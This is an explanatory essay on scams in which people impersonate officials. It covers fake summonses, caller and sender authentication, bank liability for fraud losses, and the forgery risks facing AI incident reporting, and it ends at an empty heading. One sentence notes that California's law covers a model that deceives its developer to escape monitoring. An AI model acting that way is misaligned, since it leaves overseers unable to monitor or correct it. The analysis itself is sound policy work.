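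Because companies label these messages rather than block them, the thread contains both fraudulent texts and genuine ones from organisations that have not yet registered. In ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026), the regulator's chair acknowledges this and advises people to stop and think before clicking. About a month earlier, ACMA (2026) had warned businesses that customers might ignore or delete unverified messages. The label may therefore lead people to reject some genuine texts, at least until most organisations have registered, although blocking would be worse for a clinic that forgot to apply.

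Government agencies in Taiwan send texts from a single number, the short code 111. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, said in FTV News' *Government launches ‘111’ text messaging platform* (2023) that scammers cannot imitate the number, because the government reserves short codes beginning with 1 and foreign texts arrive with longer numbers. More than 500 agencies and state-owned companies have since used it to send over 60 million messages, including bills, appointment reminders and vaccination notices, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The texts give priority to links to gov.tw addresses, which are also reserved for the government.

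Tang's claim holds only for messages that pass through the telephone network. Criminals in several countries have used portable transmitters, known as SMS blasters, that imitate a phone mast. Nearby phones connect to the transmitter and receive texts under any sender name or code, and telephone companies cannot check them. Someone must carry the equipment near the victims, so the method costs more than a mass text and brings a greater risk of arrest.

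A simpler way around a register of sender names is to text from an ordinary phone number. Australia's rules do not cover numeric senders, according to the messaging provider 1Stream. The fake court text in Alaska asked people to reply "A". People cannot reply to a sender name, so the text must have come from a number or an e-mail address, and an Australian-style register would not have labelled it.

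### Whether fraud fell or moved

Singapore has published the most useful figures, because its register has been running longest and its police count cases by type and by channel. In the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, scammers first reached victims by text in only 450 of 37,308 cases. The register probably contributed to this low number, but other measures also helped. Companies blocked about 40 million suspected scam texts that year, and the major banks stopped texting one-time passwords for card payments to customers who had a digital token, which made those customers' texts less useful to thieves.

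Meanwhile, frauds by false officials more than doubled.

| Reported cases in Singapore | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scams | 51,501 | 37,308 | −27.6% |
| Phishing | 8,552 | 6,264 | −26.8% |
| Fake friend calls | 4,179 | 1,551 | −62.9% |
| Impersonation of government officials | 1,504 | 3,363 | +123.6% |

The false officials mostly used phone calls and WhatsApp, which a text register does not cover. The number of scams of all kinds fell on these channels too, by 18.7 percent for phone calls and 32.9 percent for WhatsApp, which suggests that the fraud had not simply moved there from texts. Instead, the kind of fraud changed. Callers pretending to be old friends in need of a loan took an average of S$3,056 per case, whereas false officials took S$72,229, so a gang that already had phones and staff had good reason to change its script. The figures cannot show whether the same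 gangs did so.

Losses to people impersonating officials rose by 60.5 percent, to S$242.9 million, even though a single government sender name was already in use. Authenticating official texts therefore does not protect people from official-sounding calls, though it may have prevented an even larger rise.

Evidence from the other two countries is thinner. Taiwan's telecoms regulator told the Taipei Times (2025) that criminals were shifting to online platforms and that fraud through messaging apps was growing, while bogus international calls and texts continued. In Australia, nearly A$18 million was lost to text scams in the year before the register began, but the register is too new for a full year's comparison. Any fall in that figure would also have to be compared with losses to scams through calls and messaging apps.

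### E-mail and websites

E-mail originally had no check on the sender's address, so anyone could send a message that appeared to come from a court. The owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, can now publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail and a public key for checking signatures on its messages. A further standard, DMARC, lets the owner tell receiving servers whether to deliver messages that fail both checks, send them to spam or reject them. The recipient usually never sees a rejected message. In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to choose rejection.

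DMARC protects only the exact domain. A fraudster can register a similar one, publish a valid DMARC record for it and send signed messages that pass every check. Many mail programs also display the sender's chosen name more prominently than the address, so "FBI" can appear above an address that has nothing to do with the bureau. Hacked accounts are a worse problem because their messages come from the real domain. The false emergency data requests sent from real police mailboxes would have passed the checks.

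Reserved domains protect against lookalike addresses if people read the addresses correctly. Only American public bodies can obtain an address ending in .gov, and many other governments reserve a similar ending. The reserved ending must come at the end of the site's name, just before the first single slash, because anyone can put anything at the beginning, as the senders of the Alaska text did.

American federal websites explain how to recognize an official site in a banner at the top of the page. The version above *Federal Law Enforcement Agencies Warn of Impersonation Scam Involving Credentials and Badges*, from the Social Security Administration's inspector general, says that federal sites "often" end in .gov or .mil, so some do not. It also says that the https at the start of an address "ensures that you are connecting to the official website". That is true only for someone who has already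 checked the rest of the address, because https shows that the connection is encrypted and goes to the site named there, and a .shop site can have it too. A fraudster can also copy the banner onto a false page in a few seconds.

### Seals and codes on documents

An organisation can also embed a digital signature in a document. The European Union's eIDAS regulation of 2014 created electronic seals, which are digital signatures for organisations. The strongest kind, the "qualified" seal, requires a certificate from a provider supervised by a national authority and a private key kept in certified hardware. Courts throughout the EU must presume that a document with such a seal is unaltered and comes from the named organisation. Each member state publishes a list of approved providers, so software can automatically check the seal and trace its certificate to an approved provider.

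The seal can be checked only in the original file. A printout, screenshot or photograph shows the document but does not contain the signature, and a forger can add a green tick and the words "signature valid" to any page. Many document viewers on phones do not check signatures.

Indian courts and agencies often add a code that links to an official database and works on paper as well as on screen. The Delhi High Court's *Enforcement Directorate versus Viney Krishan Chaudhari & Anr* (2023), a two-line order that only postpones a hearing, has a digital signature and a QR code that anyone can use to compare the order with the copy on the court's portal.

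The Enforcement Directorate, whose name the Ambala callers used, has a similar system for summonses, which it had already described in a press release (Enforcement Directorate, 2021). Forgers had been using fake summonses for extortion, and Business Today (2022) linked the codes to the arrest of ten members of a gang. In October 2025, three weeks after the Ambala fraud ended, Enforcement Directorate (2025) repeated the advice and warned that fake summonses often closely resemble genuine ones.

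### One summons, from issue to check

Suppose an officer of the Enforcement Directorate issues a summons to question a shopkeeper, Meera Joshi. He creates it in the agency's computer system, which stores a record and prints a QR code and a unique passcode at the bottom of the page. The agency's *Procedure for verification of summons* also requires him to sign and stamp it and add his official e-mail address and phone number.

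Joshi receives the summons on Saturday. She can scan the code, which takes her to the agency's website, or find the site herself and choose "Verify Your Summons". Either way, she enters the passcode and sees the stored record. The passcode presumably stops strangers from searching the database to see who is under investigation. She should then compare the record with the paper, because a forger could copy the code and passcode from a genuine summons addressed to someone else. The real website would then show that other person's details.

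On Saturday, though, she will probably find nothing. Recipients can check a summons only 24 hours after its issue, not counting weekends and public holidays, according to the Free Press Journal's *ED Issues Advisory On Fake Summons Scams*. Hers should become available on Monday afternoon. The delay helps a fraudster, who can tell a victim that the record has not appeared yet. The forged orders in Ambala were dated the day of the first call, so a failed search that day would have proved nothing.

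Officers may issue summonses outside the system in exceptional circumstances, so a missing code does not prove that a summons is false. Anyone who receives a summons without a code can phone or e-mail a named assistant director in New Delhi. This exception weakens the scheme, just as banks calling from ordinary numbers would weaken the 1600 series.

Suppose a gang sends Joshi a forged summons with a QR code that leads to its own copy of the agency's website. The real address has a dot before "gov.in", whereas the gang's has a hyphen there, and the Indian domain system does not reserve that version for the state. Joshi scans the code and enters the passcode. The gang already knows her name, so the site does not need a database. The page is programmed to return "genuine summons" with her details for that passcode and an error for any other. If she tests it with a wrong passcode, the error will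 reassure her.

She has followed the official instructions and is now more convinced than before. No published case includes a false summons checker of this kind, but False Witness's copy of the FBI complaint site suggests that gangs could build one.

Joshi would have been safe if she had found the agency's website herself, since the real site has no record of the false summons. By offering the QR code as an equal alternative, the agency encourages people to trust the one part of the page that a forger controls. A safer summons would print only a number and a passcode and tell the recipient to type the address, though more people would then make mistakes or give up.

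### Video and hearing lists

C2PA, a technical standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record to a video or other file, showing who made it, with what tool, and how it was later changed. Software that supports the standard displays this record and warns the user if the file no longer matches it. A court that signed the recordings it publishes could later prove that a clip was its own if someone falsely called it a deepfake.

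The record of a video's origin is much less useful to a person watching someone pose as a judge. Many platforms and messaging apps discard the record when they compress a video. Most genuine videos never had one, so its absence is not suspicious. An ordinary WhatsApp video call has none, whether the caller is a judge or an actor.

The court's public timetable is a better check against false hearings. Indian courts publish daily cause lists that show which cases each judge will hear. D. Y. Chandrachud retired as Chief Justice in November 2024, so his name could not have been on any Supreme Court list when "Judge Chandrachud" refused bail to the Mumbai woman in 2025. A relative could have checked this without knowing anything about deepfakes.

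However, courts leave some sensitive cases off their lists or anonymise them, and an urgent hearing may take place before anyone updates the list. The callers could also have told her that the case was secret. That excuse would not work for a retired judge, but it would be enough to explain a missing case number.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves where a message came from, but an office can still sign a false record or issue an unlawful order. In Judge Yew's scenario, where a clerk enters a forged vehicle title in the county records, a digital signature on the certified copy would be valid. Joshi's passcode would also work if a corrupt officer had issued a real summons to demand a bribe. A real order can be binding even without a signature. People still need a lawyer or a higher court to find out whether an order is lawful.

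### People who do not or cannot check

These checks help only people who feel free to use them. The inspector general advises people to hang up, phone the local police on a non-emergency number, and distrust caller ID, any number the caller supplies, and any "transfer" to another official. This is good advice, but a person who believes she is in custody and under orders to tell nobody may think that checking is an offence.

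Some scam victims go on trusting the scammer even after real police officers have spoken to them. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict these victims' accounts, and they had issued 12 such orders by February 2026. That is a small number beside 3,363 cases of official impersonation, and the police use the orders only when persuasion has failed.

Some victims cannot make a safe call on their own phones. When a victim calls a bank, an Android program called FakeCall, which criminals have used in South Korea, redirects the call to the fraudster. The callers who defrauded Shweta Arya in Gurgaon also controlled her phone. Using another person's phone avoids this problem and brings in someone who is not under the callers' influence.

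Singapore has a telephone helpline, 1799, for anyone unsure whether a contact is a scam. Unlike most of the newer systems, it suits people without a smartphone. A QR code requires a camera and an internet connection, and India's caller names do not yet appear on 2G or 3G networks or on landlines. Older people are the most likely to rely on landlines and older phones, and they are also frequent targets. In Singapore, people aged 65 and over made up 34 percent of the victims of scammers posing as officials, more than any other age group.

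Authentication can also make genuine calls and texts look suspicious. Deaf people in the United States often phone through a video relay service, in which an interpreter speaks for them. One such service, Convo, told the FCC that its users' calls might receive a C, the lowest caller ID rating, and companies might then block them or mark them as spam. In Australia, participating companies can offer registered sender names only to organisations with a business number, so a group without one cannot remove the "Unverified" label from its name.

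### Privacy

Caller-name display reveals callers' identities to the people they phone. India's telecom regulator, TRAI, first recommended making the display opt-in. It later agreed with the government to switch it on by default and let users opt out, according to Business Standard's *Trai aligns with DoT on CNAP, makes caller ID service default* (2025). The default setting makes the scheme more useful against fraud, because few people would have bothered to opt in. But a tenant answering an advertisement or a source phoning a newspaper may have good reasons not to give a stranger their registered name.

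Institutions can let people check that a message is official without identifying the people who check. Taiwan's text platform does not keep recipients' details after sending a message, and readers need no account to recognise the number 111. An official look-up page need not ask visitors who they are, although its operator could still record who visits. Privacy objections to these systems are therefore much weaker than objections to a system that identifies everyone.

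A larger concern with central identity systems is who controls them. In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the national identity scheme for welfare payments, but struck down rules that made people link their identity numbers to their phones and bank accounts. In 2023 several hundred security researchers objected to a European plan to make web browsers accept government-approved certificate authorities. They feared that a state could use such an authority to impersonate websites and read people's communications, much as the hackers had done with DigiNotar's certificates.

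A single identity is also valuable to thieves. Singapore's police arrested six people over illegal sales of accounts on Singpass, the national digital identity service, and the government technology agency helped shut down more than 4,600 fraudulently created financial accounts in 2025. Such thefts also make it easier to believe a caller who says an identity number has been misused, as callers did in Mumbai and Ambala.

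## Who the law makes responsible

People who cannot or do not check a caller's story will keep losing money to scammers who pose as officials. Because the scammers are often out of reach, legislators and judges have to decide whether the loss stays with the victim or moves to a bank, telephone company or messaging platform that could have prevented it. Courts also have to decide how to treat someone who mistakes a real summons for a fake and ignores it.

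### India's Supreme Court and its forged orders

On 17 October 2025 India's Supreme Court opened a case on its own initiative after the Ambala couple wrote to the Chief Justice. Indian Masterminds' *Supreme Court Takes Suo Motu Cognisance of Digital Arrest Scams* reports that the judges would ordinarily have told the state police to hurry, but took the case themselves because forging the court's own orders went "far beyond routine cybercrime". They demanded answers from the home ministry, the CBI and the authorities in Haryana.

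In December 2025 the court ordered the CBI to investigate digital arrests. The CBI normally needs a state's consent to work there, so the judges also asked the states to give it. webindia123's *Supreme Court urges Centre to criminalise digital arrest* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government's lawyers said the CBI was investigating about 20 large cases, each with losses of at least 100 million rupees, and had left the rest to state police. The Ambala couple lost about a tenth of that minimum. Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026) counts 21,928 complaints in the first eight months of 2026, so the CBI handles only a tiny share.

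On 28 July 2026 Chief Justice Surya Kant asked the government whether digital arrest should become a separate offence, with harsher punishment and a power to freeze the accused's assets. Roy explains in *Supreme Court calls for separate offence on digital arrests* why the judges could not create the offence themselves. Article 142 of the Constitution lets the Supreme Court make any order needed to do complete justice in a case before it, but Justice Joymalya Bagchi said that this power does not include defining a crime. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta replied that a draft bill would deal with digital arrests and deepfakes.

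Digital arrest is already a crime under Indian laws against cheating, forgery, extortion and impersonating a public servant, and a court has imprisoned the false CBI officer who defrauded the Lucknow doctor. A separate offence could bring longer sentences and would give the police a single definition for counting cases. They seem to need one, since Indian Masterminds cites 17,718 incidents in the first two months of 2025, more than the Takshashila Institution gives for the whole year. However, if the bill defined the offence by the use of deepfakes, it would not cover gangs that use actors dressed as judges.

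In August, according to *SC Issues Nationwide Directives Against Digital Arrest Scams* (2026), the court gave the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, four weeks to write a procedure for mule accounts, which receive stolen money on a gang's behalf. It also told the states to adopt online systems for complaints and refunds. Only 18 states had set up centres to coordinate cybercrime work, according to The Pioneer's *SC gives RBI four weeks to frame SOP on cyber fraud accounts* (2026).

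The judges also asked officials to examine time limits on audio and video calls. A limit would interrupt the constant surveillance that keeps victims obedient and might give a relative time to reach them. But it would also cut off family and work calls, and a gang could call back.

### The proposal that banks should pay

On 29 October 2026 the court said it would examine the RBI's proposed anti-fraud rules before the RBI issued them. The judges wanted the rules to make banks compensate victims for at least their full loss when the fraud resulted from the bank's "failure of due diligence", a phrase from the order quoted in The Hitavada's *Banks must compensate digital fraudvictims if due diligencefails* (2026). The judges also wanted banks to suspend transfers that do not fit a customer's history, report them automatically and, where necessary, verify them in person.

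Roy reports in *Supreme Court to vet RBI’s digital fraud regulations before notification* that the Chief Justice asked why an unusually large transfer from a pensioner's savings should not prompt the bank to intervene. Without penalties, he said, banks "will never mend their ways". Justice Bagchi went further and asked why banks that fail to provide safeguards should not face strict liability, which means paying whether or not they were careless. The order did not adopt strict liability, so a victim would still need an investigation to find that the bank had failed, and the bank holds most of the evidence.

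Attorney General R. Venkataramani, representing the RBI, answered that bank employees had also prevented frauds and that complaints had fallen by about half. Published figures show a similar fall in reported losses, from 19.4 billion rupees in 2024 to more than 6.47 billion in the first eight months of 2026, a rate of about 9.7 billion a year. The figures cannot show whether banks, warnings or the raids in Cambodia caused the fall.

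He expected the RBI to issue the rules by 30 November and put them into operation by the end of December. On 30 November the court was still suggesting additions. According to *Digital arrest scams* (Mohanty, 2026), the judges asked the RBI to consider "velocity checks", which flag money moving unusually fast. Such a check might have flagged the account in the Delhi case, which was almost empty by the end of the day. The judges also ordered banks to release frozen money within 48 hours of a refund order unless they give written reasons for a delay. The government is considering a single compensation scheme, but the case has not yet given anyone an automatic right to a refund.

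Another change will take effect first, on 1 January 2027. RBI (2026) announced in June that it was revising its rules on customers' liability. The existing rules cover "unauthorised" transactions, such as a payment by a thief who has stolen a password. A person under digital arrest makes the transfer herself, so her bank can reply that she authorised it. The revised rules will cover fraudulent transactions more broadly. *Digital-arrest compensation* (2026), a guide from the newsletter Makhana Mornings, notes that these include payments a customer approved under coercion or duress.

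The compensation is small, though. A customer whose own negligence caused the loss can recover 85 percent of it or 25,000 rupees (under $300), whichever is less, and only once in her lifetime. The loss must not exceed 50,000 rupees, and she must report it to both her bank and the cybercrime authorities within five days.

These limits exclude most of the victims described so far. The average complaint in the 2026 figures involved about 295,000 rupees, nearly six times the maximum, and the Ambala couple lost more than 200 times the maximum. The deadline also protects victims of quick frauds better than victims of long ones. A victim whom callers watch for two weeks will miss the deadline for her first transfer before she learns that she is free to report it. Victims with larger losses will have to show that the bank was at fault.

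### Britain, Singapore and Australia

In 2018 Fiona Philipp and her husband sent £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates after a caller convinced them that they were helping the financial regulator and the National Crime Agency to protect their savings. She sued Barclays for carrying out her instructions. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to make the payments its customer orders, and that it need not refuse a payment because someone has deceived the customer. The court left the question of refunds to Parliament and regulators.

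Since October 2024 British banks have had to refund most victims who were tricked into sending money by domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, up to a total of £85,000, and the sending bank may deduct up to £100. Banks can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning, but not if they were vulnerable to the fraud. The scheme would still not cover the Philipps' transfers because they went abroad.

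The scheme's most distinctive feature is that the receiving bank pays half. Previously, a bank that let criminals open accounts lost nothing when another bank's customer sent money to those accounts. India's new rules may move slightly in this direction. RegAlert's *Reserve Bank of India (Regional Rural Banks* (2026) summarises a version for rural banks in which the RBI and both banks share the cost of small claims.

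Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing, in which criminals use a fake website to steal a customer's login details. If the bank failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending alerts, it pays. If it met its duties but the telephone company failed to block fake sender names, the telephone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework leaves out payments that customers make themselves, so it does not cover most people who transfer money to a false official.

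Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, a February 2025 law, requires businesses to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with penalties that can exceed A$50 million. It applies to an industry once a minister designates it, and the government chose to start with banks, telephone companies and digital platforms. Victims can seek compensation from any of these businesses that failed in their duties. Covering platforms matters because telephone companies cannot monitor WhatsApp calls.

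| Place | Who bears the loss if a victim pays a false official | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Sending and receiving banks, half each | £85,000; domestic transfers only |
| Singapore | Usually the victim | Shared scheme covers phishing only |
| Australia | The victim, unless a regulated business failed in its duties | Industry must be designated |
| India, from January 2027 | The bank if it was at fault, otherwise mostly the victim | Up to 25,000 rupees for small losses |

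### Arguments for and against making banks pay

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. In a digital arrest, that is unlikely to be the victim, who believes that a phone call to check would be an offence. Her bank can see that she has never sent such a sum before, and the receiving bank can see money arriving from strangers and leaving within hours. A bank clerk may also be the only person outside the fraud who speaks to her before the money goes. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) argues that banks remain responsible for preventing fraud even when customers have more control over their payments. A victim would probably switch such controls off if the false officer told her to.

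The main objection to refunds is that people who expect one may take less care. At the October hearing the Chief Justice himself expressed some impatience with the victims, and *What Kind Of People Believe They Can Get Arrested On Mobile?* (Jain, 2026) reports his shock at the scams. Refunds could plausibly make people careless about an online bargain or an investment, but they are less likely to affect someone who thinks she is obeying a judge, since she already expects the court to return her money. People may also stage frauds with an accomplice to claim refunds, which is a reason to investigate claims before paying them.

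Banks that have to reimburse fraud victims will also stop more genuine payments. In an invented example, a bank handles a million large transfers a month, of which 100 go to fraudsters posing as officials. Software that stops 80 percent of the frauds and 1 percent of the genuine transfers would catch 80 frauds and delay almost 10,000 honest customers. If each fraud would have cost 295,000 rupees, the software saves 23.6 million rupees, or about 2,360 rupees for each honest customer it delays. A brief phone call probably costs a customer less than that, but missing a deadline for buying a house would cost far more. Banks may also close the accounts of customers they consider risky, possibly including the elderly people the rules are meant to protect.

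The calculation assumes that a victim stops when her bank contacts her. But callers often coach victims to lie to bank staff, and some victims in Singapore did not believe even the police. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours, which gives relatives or the police time to intervene, although callers can control a victim for longer than that.

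Evidence that refunds reduce fraud is so far limited. Customers lost £450.7 million in 2024 through transfers they were tricked into making, 2 percent less than in 2023, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Losses then rose by 12 percent in the first half of 2025, when the new scheme was fully in force. Many banks had already been refunding victims under a voluntary code, so the new scheme was a smaller change than it looks. It has clearly moved losses from victims to banks, but it remains unproven that banks can prevent most of them.

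### Laws against impersonation

American law has long made it a crime to pose as a federal officer to obtain money, punishable by up to three years in prison. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission added a civil rule that forbids anyone in commerce to pose as a government body or falsely claim a connection with one. The rule was meant mainly to help the Commission recover money, because in 2021 the US Supreme Court had ended its usual way of obtaining refunds in court. The Commission can now seek refunds from those who break the rule, along with penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

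The rule does not depend on the technology, so it covers a man in a rented uniform as well as a cloned voice. It is less useful against political intimidation. The operators who reportedly posed as immigration officials to silence a Chinese dissident were not selling anything, so criminal law suits their conduct better. In February 2024 the Commission also proposed making companies liable for supplying tools that they know, or have reason to know, someone is using for impersonation. The existing rule applies to the impostor, but the proposal could also cover an AI company that ignored clear evidence of misuse.

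### Why labels do not bind criminals

Labelling laws apply to synthetic material whether or not anyone uses it to deceive. India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026 to cover realistic "synthetically generated" audio and images. Services that offer tools for making such material must label it and, where technically feasible, embed a permanent record of its origin. They must also try to prevent users from making unlawful material, including false documents. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check their answers.

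Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the companies that make AI systems and those that use them. Makers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Users must disclose deepfakes unless they are acting privately, outside any professional activity. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect a few days earlier, gave makers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

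A criminal gang that used a deepfake of a judge to defraud people in Europe would break the disclosure rule, but the rule would not deter it. Its members already risk years in prison for fraud, so a fine for a missing label adds almost nothing, and a label would ruin the fraud. The gang can also crop out a visible mark or run a freely available model that adds none. A physical courtroom set with a human actor as the judge needs no label because no AI made it.

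The duties mainly bind AI companies and platforms, which have addresses and assets in the countries that regulate them. A mark that survives copying could help a platform remove a fake or an investigator trace the tool. But people may trust whatever has no label. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made unmarked false headlines seem more accurate. Courts may also end up labelling genuine messages as artificial. Since 2025, Arizona's Supreme Court has used AI-generated presenters in videos explaining its rulings. A labelling rule would require a notice on those videos but not on a film of an actor posing as an Arizona judge.

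### What a state must do to inform someone

Laws on fraud and labels protect people from false notices. A separate body of law governs genuine notices, because a court must try to tell an absent person about a case before it can bind her. In the United States, this requirement comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. The leading case, *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), concerned a New York bank that managed 113 small trusts as one fund. The bank asked a court to approve its accounts, which would end the beneficiaries' right to challenge its management, and the only notice to them was a newspaper advertisement.

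The US Supreme Court held that notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances" to inform the people affected and give them a chance to object. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that "process which is a mere gesture is not due process". In that case, a bank could rely on an advertisement to notify beneficiaries it could not identify, but it had to write to those whose addresses it knew.

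In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state that learns its letter to a property owner has failed must take further reasonable steps to notify the owner, if any are practicable, before selling the property for unpaid taxes. Gary Jones had moved out of his house in Little Rock, Arkansas, and the property taxes went unpaid. The state sent two certified letters to the house, and the post office returned both as unclaimed. The state then sold the house, worth about $80,000, to Linda Flowers for about $21,000. Arkansas could have sent an ordinary letter or put a notice on the door.

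Neither case requires that the person actually learn of the proceedings. In *Dusenbery v. United States* (2002), the same court accepted a certified letter the FBI had sent to a prisoner about money it planned to keep, although nobody could prove he had received it. The test is whether the method was reasonable given what the sender knew. Someone who opens a summons and throws it away as a scam therefore has a weaker argument than Jones, because the court gets no returned envelope as a warning.

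A less famous case, *Greene v. Lindsey* (1982), may help her more. Officials in Louisville, Kentucky, announced eviction cases by posting papers on tenants' doors, though they knew that children in one housing project regularly tore the papers down. The US Supreme Court held that posting alone was inadequate there, although it is often a sensible method. By the same reasoning, a court that knows its text messages look like a widespread fraud may be unable to rely on a text alone to tell someone that she is being sued. No ruling has yet extended *Greene* this far. The problem may seldom arise, because American courts generally use texts for reminders and serve the original papers by hand or post.

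### Ignoring a real summons

There appears to be no leading judgment on a person who ignored a genuine summons because she honestly believed it was a scam. Such a case would probably follow the general rules. Service is valid if the papers are delivered by a lawful method, whatever the recipient believes about them, and a defendant cannot escape a lawsuit by refusing to take them. If she does not respond, the court can give judgment against her without hearing her side.

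She can then ask the court to reopen the case. In American federal courts, a judge may set aside a judgment for "excusable neglect" if she applies within a reasonable time and no later than a year after the judgment. Judges consider why she missed the deadline, how long she delayed, whether she acted in good faith and whether reopening would harm the other side. They usually expect her to have a plausible defence. State courts, which handle most debt and traffic cases, have their own versions of these rules. Someone who never received lawful notice is in a stronger position, because a judgment against her is generally void.

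A defendant can easily claim that she mistook a real summons for a fake, so the evidence would matter. She would be more convincing if she had reported the summons to the police as a fraud, or lived where fake court texts were circulating that month, than if she first mentioned scams after the court had ordered her to pay. The judge could still ask why she did not phone the clerk, and court warnings could count against her because many tell people to phone if they are unsure.

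If a person ignores a genuine summons because she believes it is fake, that belief could defeat a criminal charge of deliberately failing to appear. India's penal code, for example, punishes a person who "intentionally" ignores a lawful summons. But a judge can issue an arrest warrant before anyone has asked what she believed. In India, a suspect who throws away a genuine police notice because she thinks it is a digital arrest scam may then be arrested, which the notice was meant to avoid.

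## What this means for governing AI

AI companies also send and receive official papers that forgers could imitate. Laws in California and New York require the largest developers to report serious incidents, and the European Union's AI Act lets officials demand documents from them. Courts and agencies now write some of their genuine papers with AI, and AI agents have begun to file government forms, sometimes by mistake. All of this creates problems for AI governance even when forgers use no AI.

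### Rules that rely on genuine filings

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these incidents include deaths or injuries resulting from a loss of control over a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises the catastrophic risk. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours.

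The California law, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. This list does not include the sender's identity. The office can ask for it, but the list does not require the office to check that a report comes from the company named in it.

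That check matters because both developers and members of the public can file reports. The office must review what developers file, but it can choose whether to review what the public files. If someone sent thousands of invented public reports, officials could stop reading public reports and would then miss a real warning from a customer who had seen a model do something dangerous. Officials would have to review a forged report filed under a developer's name.

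Critical incidents should be very rare, so a few false reports could distort the statistics. If the office received two real reports and ten false ones in a year and counted them all, five-sixths of its recorded incidents would be false. From January 2027 the office must publish annual reports, as Fisher Phillips, another law firm, explains. The annual reports will be anonymised, so a developer could not easily spot a false incident report about itself. Officials could prevent most of this distortion by phoning the developer before counting an incident report.

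A forger could also pose as the regulator. SB 53 requires large developers to send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and it provides for a confidential channel. An impostor might collect those summaries by writing in the office's name to announce a new upload address. There is no published case of this, but criminals have obtained customer data from technology companies with false police requests, and a short deadline leaves a company less time to check. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but a forged order would probably fail because the company's lawyers would check with the Commission before it gave up the revenue.

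Audit papers are easier to fake when the customers who rely on them never deal with the auditor. When Europe ran short of face masks in 2020, some suppliers sold masks with official-looking certificates that had no legal value, and the European Safety Federation, a trade association, published examples. The EU AI Act relies on similar certificates for some high-risk systems. Buyers could catch most forgeries if they could search a public register by certificate number.

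An AI regulator can guard against imitations more easily than a court can. A court must reach millions of strangers, but probably no more than a few dozen companies build models large enough to fall under these laws, so the regulator and the companies can exchange phone numbers and public keys in advance. Someone has to read reports from the public and judge them on their content, because requiring proof of identity would deter people who fear losing their jobs.

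### Genuine papers written with AI

Gibberish in the seal helped to expose the false hearing notices in King County. Invented quotations or cases are a less reliable sign of forgery, because genuine court orders have contained them too.

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools. His order named plaintiffs who were not parties to the case, quoted words that were not in the law and cited four people's statements that were not in the court record. Wingate replaced the order after the state's lawyers questioned it. The same month Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misreported outcomes. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025, Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI search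 tool Perplexity, and Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

Wingate's first order was real, so a Mississippi official who ignored it because its invented quotations made it look forged would have risked punishment for contempt of court.

In June 2025, Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out a divorce ruling that relied on two cases that do not exist. The errors seem to have come from the husband's lawyer, who had apparently drafted the ruling for the judge to sign, a common practice. The appeals court fined the lawyer $2,500. In all three cases, someone with legal training read the ruling closely. A person who receives a traffic summons usually has no lawyer, and as courts use more AI, she will be less able to judge where a page came from by whether it looks machine-made.

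A genuine document from the right agency can also have no basis in law. One example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, expanded the next year and used no generative AI. The welfare agency compared the income that people had reported each fortnight with yearly totals from the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, a computer spread the yearly total evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

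Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and received benefits for the next six, reporting her income truthfully every fortnight. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year would show A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The agency would treat her as if she had hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits and would ask her to repay some of them.

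Benefits depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight, which an average does not show. The government conceded this in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

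Digital signatures, reserved phone numbers and a helpful clerk would all have confirmed that the Robodebt letters were genuine. The agency made checking harder by leaving the number of the dedicated helpline off the first letters, as Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017. Its more serious failure was removing a human step. Its officers had previously asked employers for pay records, but under Robodebt people had to find their own payslips, sometimes from years earlier. People who received such a letter have good reason to doubt the next one, even if they are sure the agency sent it.

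### The false tip in Philadelphia

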